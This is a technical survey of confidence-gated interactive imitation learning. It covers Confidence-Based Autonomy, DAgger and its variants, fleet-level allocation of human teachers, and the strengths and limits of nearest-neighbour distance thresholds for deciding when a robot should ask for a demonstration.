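# Confidence-gated switching between autonomy and teacher demonstration in interactive imitation learning

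## Learning from a teacher who can be asked for help

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a way of programming a robot or a simulated vehicle by showing it what to do. A person performs the task, a computer records what they did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those choices. In interactive versions, the person keeps teaching while the learner practises, so there must be a way to choose, at each moment, whether the learner acts by itself or the person shows it the right action. One way is for the learner to act when its confidence is high and otherwise stop and ask. The best-known algorithm that does this is Confidence-Based Autonomy (CBA), which Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso developed at Carnegie Mellon University between 2007 and 2009.

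The agent is the learner, which some papers call the robot, novice or student. The teacher, also called the expert, supervisor or demonstrator, shows the agent the right action. In some experiments, a program takes the place of the human teacher. The agent's state is what it senses at a given moment, written as a list of numbers.

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, which first appeared in a journal in 2009, Chernova and Veloso (2014) consider a car that travels at a fixed speed on a busy highway and has three possible actions, forward, left and right. They describe its state with four numbers: its lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of three traffic lanes. Suppose the teacher goes left when there is a slow car just ahead in the centre lane and nobody on the left. That state paired with the action "left" is one demonstration. A few hundred demonstrations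 make a table of states and actions, and working out the action for a state missing from the table is ordinary supervised learning, like labelling photographs. The resulting rule, which maps any state to an action, is the policy. It has to generalise because even this small highway has more than 600,000 states when distances are rounded to whole numbers.

### Why small errors grow

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on a fixed set of demonstrations and then lets it run. Its well-known weakness is covariate shift, in which the agent drifts away from the states in its training data. Supervised learning assumes that the examples a system encounters in use resemble those it was trained on, but an imitator's actions determine what it senses next. One wrong action can put the agent in a state the teacher never visited, where the policy has no demonstrations to follow and the next action is more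 likely to be wrong as well.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The agent often got stuck against an obstacle, since no demonstration began from that position. More demonstrations did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

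Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the teacher's with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier that the policy's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. This is because the agent has a chance of about ε of leaving the taught path at each of the T steps, and may then incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, which is the highest total cost possible, so the bound is uninformative in this case. If errors do not carry the agent off the taught path, each one adds at most 1 to the total cost, and the expected extra cost is at most Tε, which is 1 in this example.

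The truth for a given task usually lies somewhere between. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one and, in use, has only its own earlier predictions to work from. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

which for the same numbers comes to about 29. An error rate of one in a hundred during training turns into nearly one in three.

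The extra cost of the agent's errors depends mostly on whether a mistake can be undone. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. For a policy with error rate ε in the states that the agent itself reaches, Ross and colleagues prove an extra cost of at most uTε. If the teacher can get back to normal driving within a few steps, u is a small constant and this bound grows in proportion to T. If the agent drives off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

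So the teacher has to supply correct actions for the states that the agent reaches. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, does this in rounds. The first policy is trained on ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, the teacher gives the correct action for every state the policy visits, and the policy is retrained on these state-action pairs together with all the earlier ones. Optionally, the agent carries out the teacher's action instead of its own on a random fraction β of the steps, with β shrinking from round to round. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes DAgger in much the same way, as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data.

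Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images in each round and counting falls per lap. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps because the human teacher's laps were all much alike. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The theory behind DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies produced so far is good. It does not limit how often the kart falls during training, which would be a serious problem for a real car on a road.

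DAgger also requires a lot of work from the teacher, who must label every state, including those in which the agent is driving badly and the teacher cannot intervene. A planning program can do this indefinitely, but it is harder for people, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. When β is zero, the human's steering has no effect on the car, so they get none of the feedback that people rely on to steer well. When β is above zero, control switches back and forth at random, which feels like lag in the steering, and people tend to respond to lag by overcorrecting. Raising β gives the human more control, but at β = 1 the method is behavioural cloning again. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory value always exists.

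### Who chooses the demonstrations

If labelling every state is too much, someone or something has to choose which states get a demonstration. The simplest arrangement is for the teacher to choose in advance, but teachers are not especially good at this. In tests for her doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, Chernova (2009) found that teachers tend to give redundant demonstrations, which she attributes to the agent and teacher representing knowledge differently. The teacher can see that a car drives badly, but not which region of the state space lacks data.

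Alternatively, the teacher can watch the agent practise and step in. The rule that decides who acts at each step is called the gate. Here the teacher decides, so the method is called teacher-gated (or human-gated, the "HG" in HG-DAgger). The agent drives until the teacher judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The teacher then takes the wheel, keeps control until the car is back in a safe state, and returns control to the agent. Only the teacher's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

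Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, then trained for five rounds that each added about 2,000 more. In the real car, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. These counts are small and come from five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further tests. In simulation, DAgger's learning curve became unstable in the later rounds as the human's share of control fell. That fits their account of degraded labels, though they did not measure label quality directly.

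The weak point of a teacher-gated method is the teacher's attention. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Their policy was a group of neural networks, and they used the spread among the networks' outputs as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. In simulation, runs that began in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that began below it, and left the road 20 times as often. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to judge the finished policy and left automatic switching for later work.

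In an agent-gated method, the agent decides when to ask for help, so the teacher doesn't have to watch constantly. Chernova's thesis used agent gating to let one person train as many as seven robots at once. CBA is mainly agent-gated, but it also lets the teacher correct an action the agent has chosen, so the teacher still has reason to watch.

Kelly and colleagues call CBA the method closest to theirs, but they object to the agent's requests for help because these bring back the switching of control that they blame for bad labels. I think the objection is strongest for a moving vehicle under continuous steering. A CBA agent stops before it asks, and the teacher picks one action from a short list, so there is little chance of lag or overcorrection.

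Another problem is that the teacher may be busy with something else when the request arrives, and the situation may have changed by the time the teacher understands it (Grollman, 2010, *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*). Frequent requests are also a nuisance, and an agent that asks only when its confidence is low gives no warning before a confident mistake.

Active learning is an established branch of machine learning that chooses which examples to have labelled when data are plentiful and labels are expensive. A program that sorts medical scans can search a whole archive and send a radiologist the hundred scans it classifies with least certainty. An agent in the middle of a task can ask only about its current state. To ask about another state, it would first have to get there, perhaps through actions it has not yet learned. It also cannot postpone the question to compare it with later ones,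 because if it does not ask, it acts, and the action has consequences. The gate therefore has to both collect useful data and prevent bad actions, and a request may achieve only one of these. It may prevent a collision but teach the agent little, or improve the policy in a state where the agent would have acted correctly anyway.

### Forerunners of CBA and its assumptions

The idea of asking for help when uncertain is older than CBA. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, worked with agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. As Chernova and Veloso describe his "Ask for Help" framework, an agent asked other agents for advice when it rated all available actions about equally. Inamura, Inaba and Inoue (1999) and Lockerd and Breazeal (2004) had robots make similar requests to human teachers. According to Chernova and Veloso, both groups compared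 confidence with a single fixed threshold set by hand.

The method closest to CBA is Dogged Learning, which Daniel Grollman and Odest Chadwicke Jenkins published in 2007. In Chernova and Veloso's summary, the robot shows the teacher how certain it is, and the teacher may then choose to demonstrate. In Grollman's description, confidence also helps determine who controls the robot. The learned policy and the teacher each propose an action with a confidence attached, and an arbitration rule uses the two values to decide which action the robot carries out. If the winning confidence is still below a set limit, a default controller takes over, which can prompt the teacher for a demonstration. On that description, the two methods are more similar than the CBA paper suggests. Grollman considers the main difference to be that Dogged Learning estimates continuous quantities such as motor commands,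 while CBA picks from a list of actions. Chernova and Veloso add that CBA adjusts its thresholds to the data.

CBA rests on several assumptions:

- The state is a list of features, continuous or discrete, drawn from what the agent can sense. Chernova and Veloso model the task as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.
- The actions form a finite set, such as forward, left and right.
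- The policy is a classifier that reports a confidence along with its chosen action. Any type of classifier will do if it meets this condition.
- The teacher is competent at the task. No knowledge of machine learning is necessary, but the agent aims only to imitate, so the quality of the demonstrations limits what it can learn.
- The agent can pause between one action and the next.

The last of these restricts CBA's use the most, because a car at 60 miles per hour cannot stop and wait for an answer the way a robot sorting balls on a floor can. In Chernova and Veloso's driving experiment, the simulator stopped the traffic whenever the agent asked for help.

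## The control loop and its non-blocking requests

Confident Execution is the part of CBA in which the agent decides, before each action, whether to act or to ask. Chernova and Veloso write it as a loop of twenty lines. In plainer words, with T for the set of demonstrations, s for the agent's state and τ for a threshold, it runs like this:

```
 1  T ← empty
 2  τ_conf ← infinity
 3  τ_dist ← 0
 4  at every timestep:
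 5    if the last action has finished:
 6      s ← current sensor readings
 7      d ← distance from s to the nearest demonstration in T
 8      a_p, c ← the classifier's action for s, and its confidence
 9      if c > τ_conf and d < τ_dist:
10        carry out a_p
11      otherwise:
12        signal a request
13        a_d ← the teacher's action, if one has arrived
14        if a_d has arrived:
15          add the pair (s, a_d) to T
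16          retrain the classifier on T
17          recalculate τ_conf and τ_dist
18          carry out a_d
19    otherwise:
20      let the action run
```

Lines 1 to 3 run once, when the agent has no demonstrations and therefore no policy. The lines after them repeat at each timestep.

Line 5 comes first because the agent makes decisions only between actions, and the loop does nothing while an action is running. Some actions are fairly long. In one of Chernova's tests, "forward" moved a robot dog about 20 cm. The gate cannot stop a bad action halfway through, so an agent with longer actions has fewer chances to ask for a demonstration.

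When the action ends, the agent reads its sensors and computes the distance d from the current state to the most similar demonstrated state, and the classifier's confidence c in its proposed action. The agent acts only if c is above the confidence threshold and d is below the distance threshold. Low confidence is typical of an ambiguous state, where the teacher chose different actions in similar situations. A large distance means the state is unfamiliar, with no demonstration nearby.

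If either comparison fails, the agent stays where it is, signals for help and checks for an answer. Once the teacher has picked an action, the agent stores it with the current state, retrains its classifier, recalculates both thresholds from the enlarged data set and carries out the action. Because each demonstration is also a step in the task, the agent gets past the point where it was stuck, and the teacher doesn't need to set up separate lessons. Learning is complete when the agent can do the task repeatedly without asking for help.

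### The starting values

Either starting threshold is enough to prevent autonomous action, because the agent must pass both comparisons in line 9 to act on its own. The first fails because no confidence is greater than infinity. The second fails because d is never below 0, even when the current state exactly matches a demonstration. If a programmer accidentally gave one threshold an ordinary value, the agent would therefore still ask.

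Chernova and Veloso chose infinity because there is no classifier at the start and they wanted the teacher to control the agent during this stage. Lines 7 and 8 have no data on the first pass, so a real program must use placeholder values for d and c. Any finite values will do, because none can pass the test.

Read literally, line 17 replaces these values after the first demonstration, although in practice the distance threshold needs at least two because it depends on the spacing between demonstrations. After that, the agent keeps requesting demonstrations mainly because it has so little data, and how well this protects it depends on thresholds it calculates from a handful of examples.

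Chernova's software also lets the teacher override the confidence gate. In "non-interactive" mode, the agent requests a demonstration at every step, which is convenient for showing it the whole task once at the beginning. In "autonomous" mode, it always follows its policy.

### A worked example

Suppose that after some training, the thresholds are 0.63 for confidence and 3.0 for distance. The table shows an agent over six timesteps, with made-up readings.

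| Step | Situation | c | d | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Ready for its next action | 0.91 | 1.2 | Follows its policy |
| t2 | Action still running | – | – | Nothing new |
| t3 | Action finished | 0.58 | 0.9 | Pauses and asks |
| t4 | No answer, same scene | 0.58 | 0.9 | Senses again and keeps asking |
| t5 | No answer, scene has changed | 0.80 | 1.1 | Resumes unaided |
| t6 | Action finished | 0.95 | 4.2 | Asks, and the teacher answers |

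At t3 a demonstration is close by, since 0.9 is well below 3.0, but the confidence of 0.58 is too low, so the agent stops. By t5 something around it has moved, perhaps a car that was blocking its lane. The new state passes both comparisons and the agent carries on. The request ended without a demonstration, so the policy is unchanged, and the agent will ask again if it returns to its t3 state.

An agent that checked only confidence would have acted at t6, where confidence is the highest in the table. But the nearest demonstration is 4.2 away, so the classifier is extrapolating. This time the teacher answers the request. The agent adds the new pair to its data, retrains, and recalculates its thresholds, so they may differ from 0.63 and 3.0 at the next step.

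### Sensing while waiting

The simplest way to program a request is as a blocking call, which halts the program until a result comes back. Chernova and Veloso (2008), in *Teaching Multi-Robot Coordination using Demonstration of Communication and State Sharing*, summarise an earlier version of Confident Execution in this form. The robot reads its state once, requests a demonstration, waits for it, and stores it with the state it read before asking.

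They used it to teach two humanoid robots to sort coloured balls into bins. Each robot had its own queue of balls and could pass balls down a ramp to the other. Suppose one robot's queue is empty and the robot asks the teacher what to do. Before the teacher replies, a yellow ball arrives from the other robot. The teacher sees the ball and selects "sort right". With a blocking call, the robot would record "sort right" as the correct action for an empty queue.

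The loop published in 2009 avoids this because its requests are non-blocking. If no answer has arrived by line 13, the timestep ends and the next one starts with a new sensor reading. The agent stays still but repeats both comparisons each timestep. When an answer comes, the agent pairs it with the most recent state, which Chernova and Veloso consider the one the teacher is most likely to be responding to. In the ball-sorting example, the robot would correctly store "sort right" with the yellow ball.

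Repeated testing also allows a request to lapse, as it did at t5. This spares the teacher a question that no longer matters, but the agent learns nothing from the lapsed request. A person who walks up to a waiting robot may also set it moving again, because their presence changes what its sensors detect.

Noisy sensors are another possible problem, because an agent that tests its state many times may eventually pass by chance. If noise gives each reading a 5% chance of passing, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The agent would then resume in a state where it should have waited. Requiring several passes in a row or averaging the readings would reduce the risk. In a corridor test, Chernova's robot stood still and averaged 15 consecutive readings of its infrared sensor before each decision.

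Non-blocking requests don't entirely solve the problem of mismatched answers, because a teacher takes a second or two to look at the scene, decide and press a button. If the state changes in that time, the answer is paired with a state the teacher didn't judge. The mismatch is only as long as the teacher's reaction time, whereas with a blocking call it can be as long as the whole wait. But the classifier still trains on the wrong pair as if it were any other demonstration. A program could instead keep a short history of states and attach the answer to the one from a moment earlier, though it would need a good estimate of how quickly the teacher reacts.

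The order of the lines creates a smaller gap, because the agent compares its readings with the thresholds before it looks for an answer. If the scene changes just as the teacher responds, the agent follows its own policy and never reaches line 13. Chernova's software treats an action the teacher selects while the robot is acting by itself as a correction, so a late answer could enter the data as a correction of something the teacher had not yet seen.

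Chernova gives robot soccer as another task, besides fast driving, in which an agent can't stand still, because the state of play can change significantly in three seconds. Stopping may also alter the state. If speed is one of the features, a robot that has stopped to ask has a speed of zero, so it learns from the teacher's answer what to do when stationary. Chernova suggests two ways to teach such tasks without pauses: relying entirely on corrections, which means many mistakes during learning, or having the teacher review a recording afterwards.

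### How the teacher finds out

A request is useful only if the teacher notices it. In Chernova's experiments, Sony's robot dog AIBO lit up LEDs on its head and back and sent a wireless message to the teacher's computer. Sony's humanoid QRIO asked aloud, "What should I do now?", opened its arms and lit the LEDs on its head.

The teacher replies through a window on the computer. A bar across the top is grey while the robot is acting, red when it is waiting for a demonstration, and black if the connection has failed. The robot's current state and a list of the actions it can perform appear below the bar. While the robot waits, the window also shows the action its policy currently rates highest.

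The state display is there because the teacher and the robot have different information. In the ball-sorting task, a robot can detect whether its partner's queue is empty only through a wireless message. The teacher can see both queues, but not whether the message got through. Without the display, the teacher might choose an action for a situation that the robot cannot detect.

Showing the agent's best guess lets the teacher approve a correct choice quickly, but it may also lead a hurried teacher to approve a wrong one. If the teacher selects the wrong action by accident, an undo button removes the last demonstration from the data, but it cannot reverse what the robot has already done.

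### One teacher and up to seven robots

Requests become harder to manage when one person answers several robots. Chernova tested this with one, three, five and seven AIBOs on an open floor with three coloured beacons around the edge. Each robot started in the middle and had to find a beacon with room and stop there. With seven robots, the limit was three per beacon, and a robot had to look for another beacon if its own became too crowded. The available actions were forward, left, right, search and stop.

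A robot's state included its distance and angle to each beacon and the number of robots already there, so one robot's arrival could change the right action for another. Each robot ran its own copy of the loop and learned its own policy. Training continued until all of them did the task correctly without requesting demonstrations. The same person taught every session, after first doing a practice run of each that did not count.

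A lone robot waited an average of 2 seconds for a demonstration, while robots in the group of seven waited 12. The seven robots needed 298 demonstrations in total, so their waits add up to about an hour, or roughly eight and a half minutes per robot in a 95-minute session. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The number of demonstrations per robot rose only slightly, which Chernova attributes to the beacon counts, which can take more values when there are more robots, so there are more states to learn.

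Demand on the teacher was much more uneven than the averages suggest. A single robot's requests lasted a few seconds each. With seven robots, there was a 3.5-minute period when at least one was always waiting, and the teacher spent more than 13 minutes of the session with several requests pending at once. Chernova thinks the longest such period may grow exponentially with the number of robots, but four group sizes are too few to establish that.

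Most of the waiting happened early, because each robot began with a burst of requests, and these bursts coincide when all the robots start together. Chernova measured autonomy as the percentage of actions that a robot chose for itself, and plotted the average over training for the group of five. The early requests covered the most common states, and the robots then quickly reached 80 to 95% autonomy. The rest of training went into refining the policy and dealing with rarer states. The curve doesn't measure how often the robots' actions were correct.

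Chernova tried two ways to reduce the teacher's workload, both with seven robots. The first staggered the starts, adding a robot only when the earlier ones were choosing about 80% of their actions themselves. The second started all the robots together but had them pool their demonstrations and learn a single policy.

| Arrangement for seven robots | Demonstrations | Training time | Average wait |
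|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, all start together | 298 | 95 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Separate policies, staggered starts | 284 | about 12% longer | 4.5 seconds |
| One shared policy, all start together | 44 | 23 minutes | 1.2 seconds |

Staggering the robots' starts spread the same work over a longer session and cut the longest unbroken period of requests from 3.5 minutes to about one. Training took longer because the robots that started first kept meeting new states as others joined them. For example, a robot that has learned to walk to a beacon while alone on the floor still has to learn what to do when the beacon is full.

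The shared policy saved far more. It needed 44 demonstrations, about as many as each robot needed on average when they learned separately (298 divided by 7 is about 43). The average wait was even shorter than for a robot with the teacher to itself. Chernova explains that a demonstration for one robot often resolved other waiting robots' requests. This depends on non-blocking requests. Each demonstration retrains the policy for the whole group, and any waiting robot whose state now passes both comparisons can proceed. With blocking calls, each robot would have kept waiting for its own demonstration.

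Pooling works only when the robots have the same job. The two ball-sorting robots handled different colours, so a shared policy would have been wrong for one of them unless the state identified the robot.

The beacon task also tolerated delays well. A robot waiting 12 seconds on an empty floor comes to no harm, and Chernova found that the delays did not affect what the robots learned, though she adds that they might in other tasks. CBA's driving experiment could not test this because it paused the traffic. The beacon study also had only one teacher, so it cannot show how much the waits would vary from person to person.

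### Allocating teachers across a fleet

CBA has no rule for which robot the teacher should help first. Each robot runs its own loop and ignores the others' requests. That is manageable with seven robots, but companies now operate much larger fleets with only a few people on call. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of which robot to help as a problem in its own right.

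The robots work independently but share one policy. At every timestep, a priority function scores each robot, and free teachers go to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a teacher is free. A teacher who takes control of a robot must keep it for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. In simulation, a minimum of five timesteps worked better than one, which let teachers leave too soon, and better than twenty or more, which kept them longer than necessary.

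Hoque and colleagues propose a scoring rule called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It gives priority first to robots that have failed and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then to those with the most uncertain policies, and then to those that seem likely to fail soon. For an initial period, however, it leaves the fallen robots where they are and uses the teachers' time for demonstrations, since a robot with a poor policy would probably fall again.

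A CBA agent stands still until a teacher answers its request. In Fleet-DAgger, an uncertain robot continues with its own policy if no teacher is available, and only robots that have already failed stand idle. A shortage of teachers therefore delays a CBA fleet, but leads a Fleet-DAgger fleet to make more mistakes.

To compare scoring rules, Hoque and colleagues calculate the return on human effort. For M teachers and N robots, it is the expected value of

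(M/N) × (total reward earned by the fleet) / (1 + total time teachers spend helping).

In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task. A fall lowers the return only because a teacher must spend time resetting the robot and the robot completes fewer tasks. They acknowledge that other goals are possible, such as minimising failures where safety is critical.

They simulated 100 robots with ten programs as teachers, in two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turns a cube. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. More teachers were not always better. In the walking tasks, ten teachers gave the highest return, and a fleet with 50 completed hardly more tasks than one with 25. Robots fell faster than a single teacher could reset them, so it was constantly busy with resets.

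C.U.R.'s advantage is less clear in the trained policies, which Hoque and colleagues ran for another 10,000 timesteps with no help except resets. In the cube task, the policy from C.U.R. succeeded 6,033 times. One trained with the same expected amount of help, given to robots at random, succeeded 7,360 times, although it also dropped the cube more often. A policy from a method that ranked robots by uncertainty first, which is closest to CBA's approach, succeeded 3,032 times, though it may not have received as much help. C.U.R. did better than random allocation in both walking tasks, but in one the difference was small (771 successes against 746). So requesting help where the policy is uncertain doesn't always produce the most useful training data. Random help also covers ordinary states, which C.U.R.'s training data for the cube task may have lacked.

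With four real robot arms and two human teachers, C.U.R. was only slightly ahead. Hoque and colleagues think uncertainty was a poorer guide here because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The policy then becomes uncertain in states where any of those actions would work and the robot doesn't need help.

The formal model also leaves out much of what made Chernova's robots wait. In the model, teachers understand every robot's situation perfectly, switch between robots instantly, and communicate without the delays of real networks. *MoRoCo* (2025), which presents a system for several operators and many robots with restricted communication, identifies the timely exchange of requests as a challenge that research had not yet formally addressed. *HECTOR* (2026), about a system in which an operator and a mixed fleet can send each other requests, describes protocols for large fleets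 under changing conditions as still largely unexplored.

Dividing the teacher's job can make switching easier. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve real robots. A floor operator watches the robots, resets the scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. The robot stops and discards its planned actions while the system alerts a teleoperator, who stays in one place, sees through the robot's cameras and takes over with virtual-reality controls. This frees the teleoperator from watching all twelve robots, and the floor operator can work without the weeks or months of practice that skilled remote control can require.

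The system can also call the teleoperator without the floor operator. Zhai and colleagues train a model to predict takeovers. They use camera recordings from each of the floor operator's interventions as examples of a robot that needs help, and recordings from ordinary operation as examples of one that can continue. The robots therefore learn when to request help by imitating the floor operator's decisions to step in, whereas in CBA requests depend only on the agent's confidence and its distance from the data.

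After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95% of trials on four laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks. It is hard to tell how much the division of labour contributed, because Zhai and colleagues' controlled comparisons test a different part of the system, which selects the useful parts of the robots' own recordings for training.

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, go further by using teachers' demonstrations only in the early stages. They begin with ordinary demonstrations, then move to teacher-gated training with HG-DAgger. The system leaves out the first moments of each takeover, when people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly. This partly remedies the bad labels that Kelly and colleagues attributed to switching.

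From then on, the robots learn from their own successful runs. When a run fails, the system finds parts of successful runs that resemble the moments before the failure and gives those parts more weight in training. With 96 robots, this raised the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. People still have to mark each run as a success or failure and reset the scene, but they no longer need to demonstrate the task. Because the robots have to fail to find out which parts of the task need more practice, the method is acceptable when the worst outcome is a badly packed phone, but not for driving in traffic.

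## Distance to the training data

A CBA agent recognises an unfamiliar state by measuring how far it is from the demonstrations. A state with D features is a point in D-dimensional space, and the distance between two states s and t is the ordinary Euclidean one:

d(s, t) = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (s_D − t_D)²]

The agent calculates this distance from its current state to every demonstration and keeps the smallest. It also calculates the average distance from a demonstration to its nearest neighbour in the data set. Chernova and Veloso set the threshold at three times this average.

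The factor of three is a rule of thumb, but calculating the threshold requires no knowledge of the task. If a programmer converted every feature from metres to centimetres, the distances and the threshold would both grow a hundredfold, so the agent would make the same decisions.

### Why confidence is not enough

The distance test is needed because low confidence alone can miss unfamiliar states. Chernova and Veloso give the example of demonstrations arranged in a ring with nothing in the middle. Many classifiers are most confident at the empty centre, which is far from all the data.

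If a classifier fits a single Gaussian to the demonstrations of each action, the Gaussian peaks at their average, which can be far from any of them. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring, the peak is at its centre. Something similar could happen in highway driving. Suppose the teacher chose "forward" when the nearest car in the lane was 20 units ahead and also when it was 20 units behind. The average is zero, so a single Gaussian for "forward" would peak where the two cars touch. Chernova and Veloso's driving policy used several Gaussians for each action, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

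The distance test handles both cases. If the ring has a radius of 10 and its points are 1 apart, the threshold is 3. The centre is 10 from the nearest demonstration, so the agent asks for help there however confident the classifier is.

### How the threshold can mislead

The average spacing is a crude summary of a data set, and two examples with invented numbers show how it can mislead. In both, each state is a single number, so the demonstrations lie on a line.

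| Demonstrations | Average spacing | Threshold | Current state | Distance to nearest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Asks |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | May act |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.55 | 0.45 | May act |
| 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1, 3, 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.55 | 0.45 | Asks |

In the first two rows, the extra demonstration at 10 is no closer to 6.5 than the one at 3. It changes the result only because its nearest neighbour is 7 away, which raises the average nearest-neighbour distance to (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 7)/5 = 2.2. This outlier loosens the gate enough that the agent may now act anywhere between 3 and 10, although the teacher has demonstrated nothing in that gap.

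Confident Execution tends to produce outliers, because the agent asks for help in unfamiliar states and each answer adds a demonstration far from the rest. An outlier raises the threshold most when there are few demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations spaced 1 apart, an outlier 7 away raises it only from 3 to about 3.2. Using the median spacing instead of the mean would keep the threshold at 3 in this example.

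In the last two rows, the teacher has demonstrated four more states, each very close to an old one. The extra demonstrations lower the average spacing to 0.1, so the agent must now ask for a demonstration in a state where it could previously act. This could easily happen with continuous driving, because the simulator recorded five demonstrations a second in the initial session and consecutive states can be very similar. If every demonstration has an exact duplicate, the threshold is zero and the agent cannot act even in a state identical to a demonstration. A programmer could prevent this by discarding near-duplicates before calculating the average.

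### Choosing and scaling the features

Scaling all the features by the same factor is harmless, but their sizes relative to one another matter a great deal. In the driving task, the lane number takes five values, while the distances to other cars run from −25 to 25. Moving two lanes, from the centre to a shoulder, changes the state by 2. Another car being 3 units further ahead changes it by 3, which is a bigger difference in Euclidean distance, even though a car already on the left shoulder can't go any further left. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would make the features equally variable, but not necessarily equally important.

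A feature can also jump when the situation has hardly changed. The driving agent senses only the nearest car in each lane, ahead or behind. If one car is 20 units behind and another is just over 20 ahead, the reading is −20. A moment later, the faster-moving agent is slightly closer to the car in front, and the reading becomes 20, which moves the state by 40 units.

Irrelevant features cause unnecessary requests for demonstrations. If a programmer included the battery level in the state, a robot could stop and ask for help in a scene it had seen many times, just because its battery was lower than before.

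### What changes in high dimensions

The original tasks needed very few features. Chernova's corridor robot had three, the distances to the nearest obstacle on the left, right and ahead. Robots that use cameras have far more. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied robots that had between 274 and 6,732 features, even after a neural network had condensed the images.

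Searching for the nearest demonstration takes more computation and memory as the number of demonstrations and features grows. With 1,000 demonstrations of four features, a query takes 4,000 subtractions. With a million recorded frames of 6,732 features, it takes 6.7 billion, and the data fill about 27 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number. Search trees avoid most of the comparisons when there are few features, but they lose much of this advantage when there are many.

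More fundamentally, distances become less informative as the number of features, D, grows. Suppose each feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such numbers averages 1/6, so two random states are typically about √(D/6) apart. As D grows, the variations in individual features average out, and nearly all pairs of states are almost the same distance apart. With 6,732 features, that distance is about 33.5 and varies by less than 1% from pair to pair. Even the nearest of 1,000 demonstrations is about 33 away.

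Three times this spacing is about 98, but the two most distant states possible, with every feature at 0 in one and 1 in the other, are only √6,732 ≈ 82 apart. The distance test would therefore accept every state. Real image features are strongly related to one another, so the effect is weaker in practice. Recorded video can also cause the opposite problem, since successive frames are nearly identical and can push the threshold close to zero.

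Raw pixels are especially unsuitable for measuring distance to the training data. A slight camera movement changes almost every pixel but may not affect the task, and a missing screw may make the task impossible even though it changes only a few pixels.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, make a similar objection. They describe confidence measures such as CBA's nearest-neighbour distance as hard-coded for a particular task, and argue that they struggle with high-dimensional observations and do not generalise between tasks. They are commenting on earlier work that they did not test. The arithmetic above supports their point about high-dimensional observations. Their point about generalisation is only partly fair, because the threshold adjusts to each data set, though someone still has to choose and scale the features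 for every new task.

### Distance in a learned representation

One option is to measure distance between a neural network's features instead of between raw observations. A policy that takes in camera images converts each one into a list of numbers, its features, before choosing an action. Training tends to preserve the differences that affect the action, so two images with similar features are more likely to need similar actions.

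Xu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which they call PCA-kmeans and credit to Liu and colleagues. It compresses the features of the training images, groups them into 64 clusters, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Searching 64 centres instead of the whole data set takes little compute. *SAFE* (2025), on failure detection in policies that follow written instructions, includes a baseline that searches individual examples, using 1, 5 or 10 neighbours. Using several neighbours prevents a single stray example from making the area around it look familiar.

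Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the search altogether. They work with vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of actions. Seligmann and colleagues fix the noise, so that differences in the features come only from the observation. They then run the training data through the model and record the features just before its last layer, f, with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The novelty of a new observation is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

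(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

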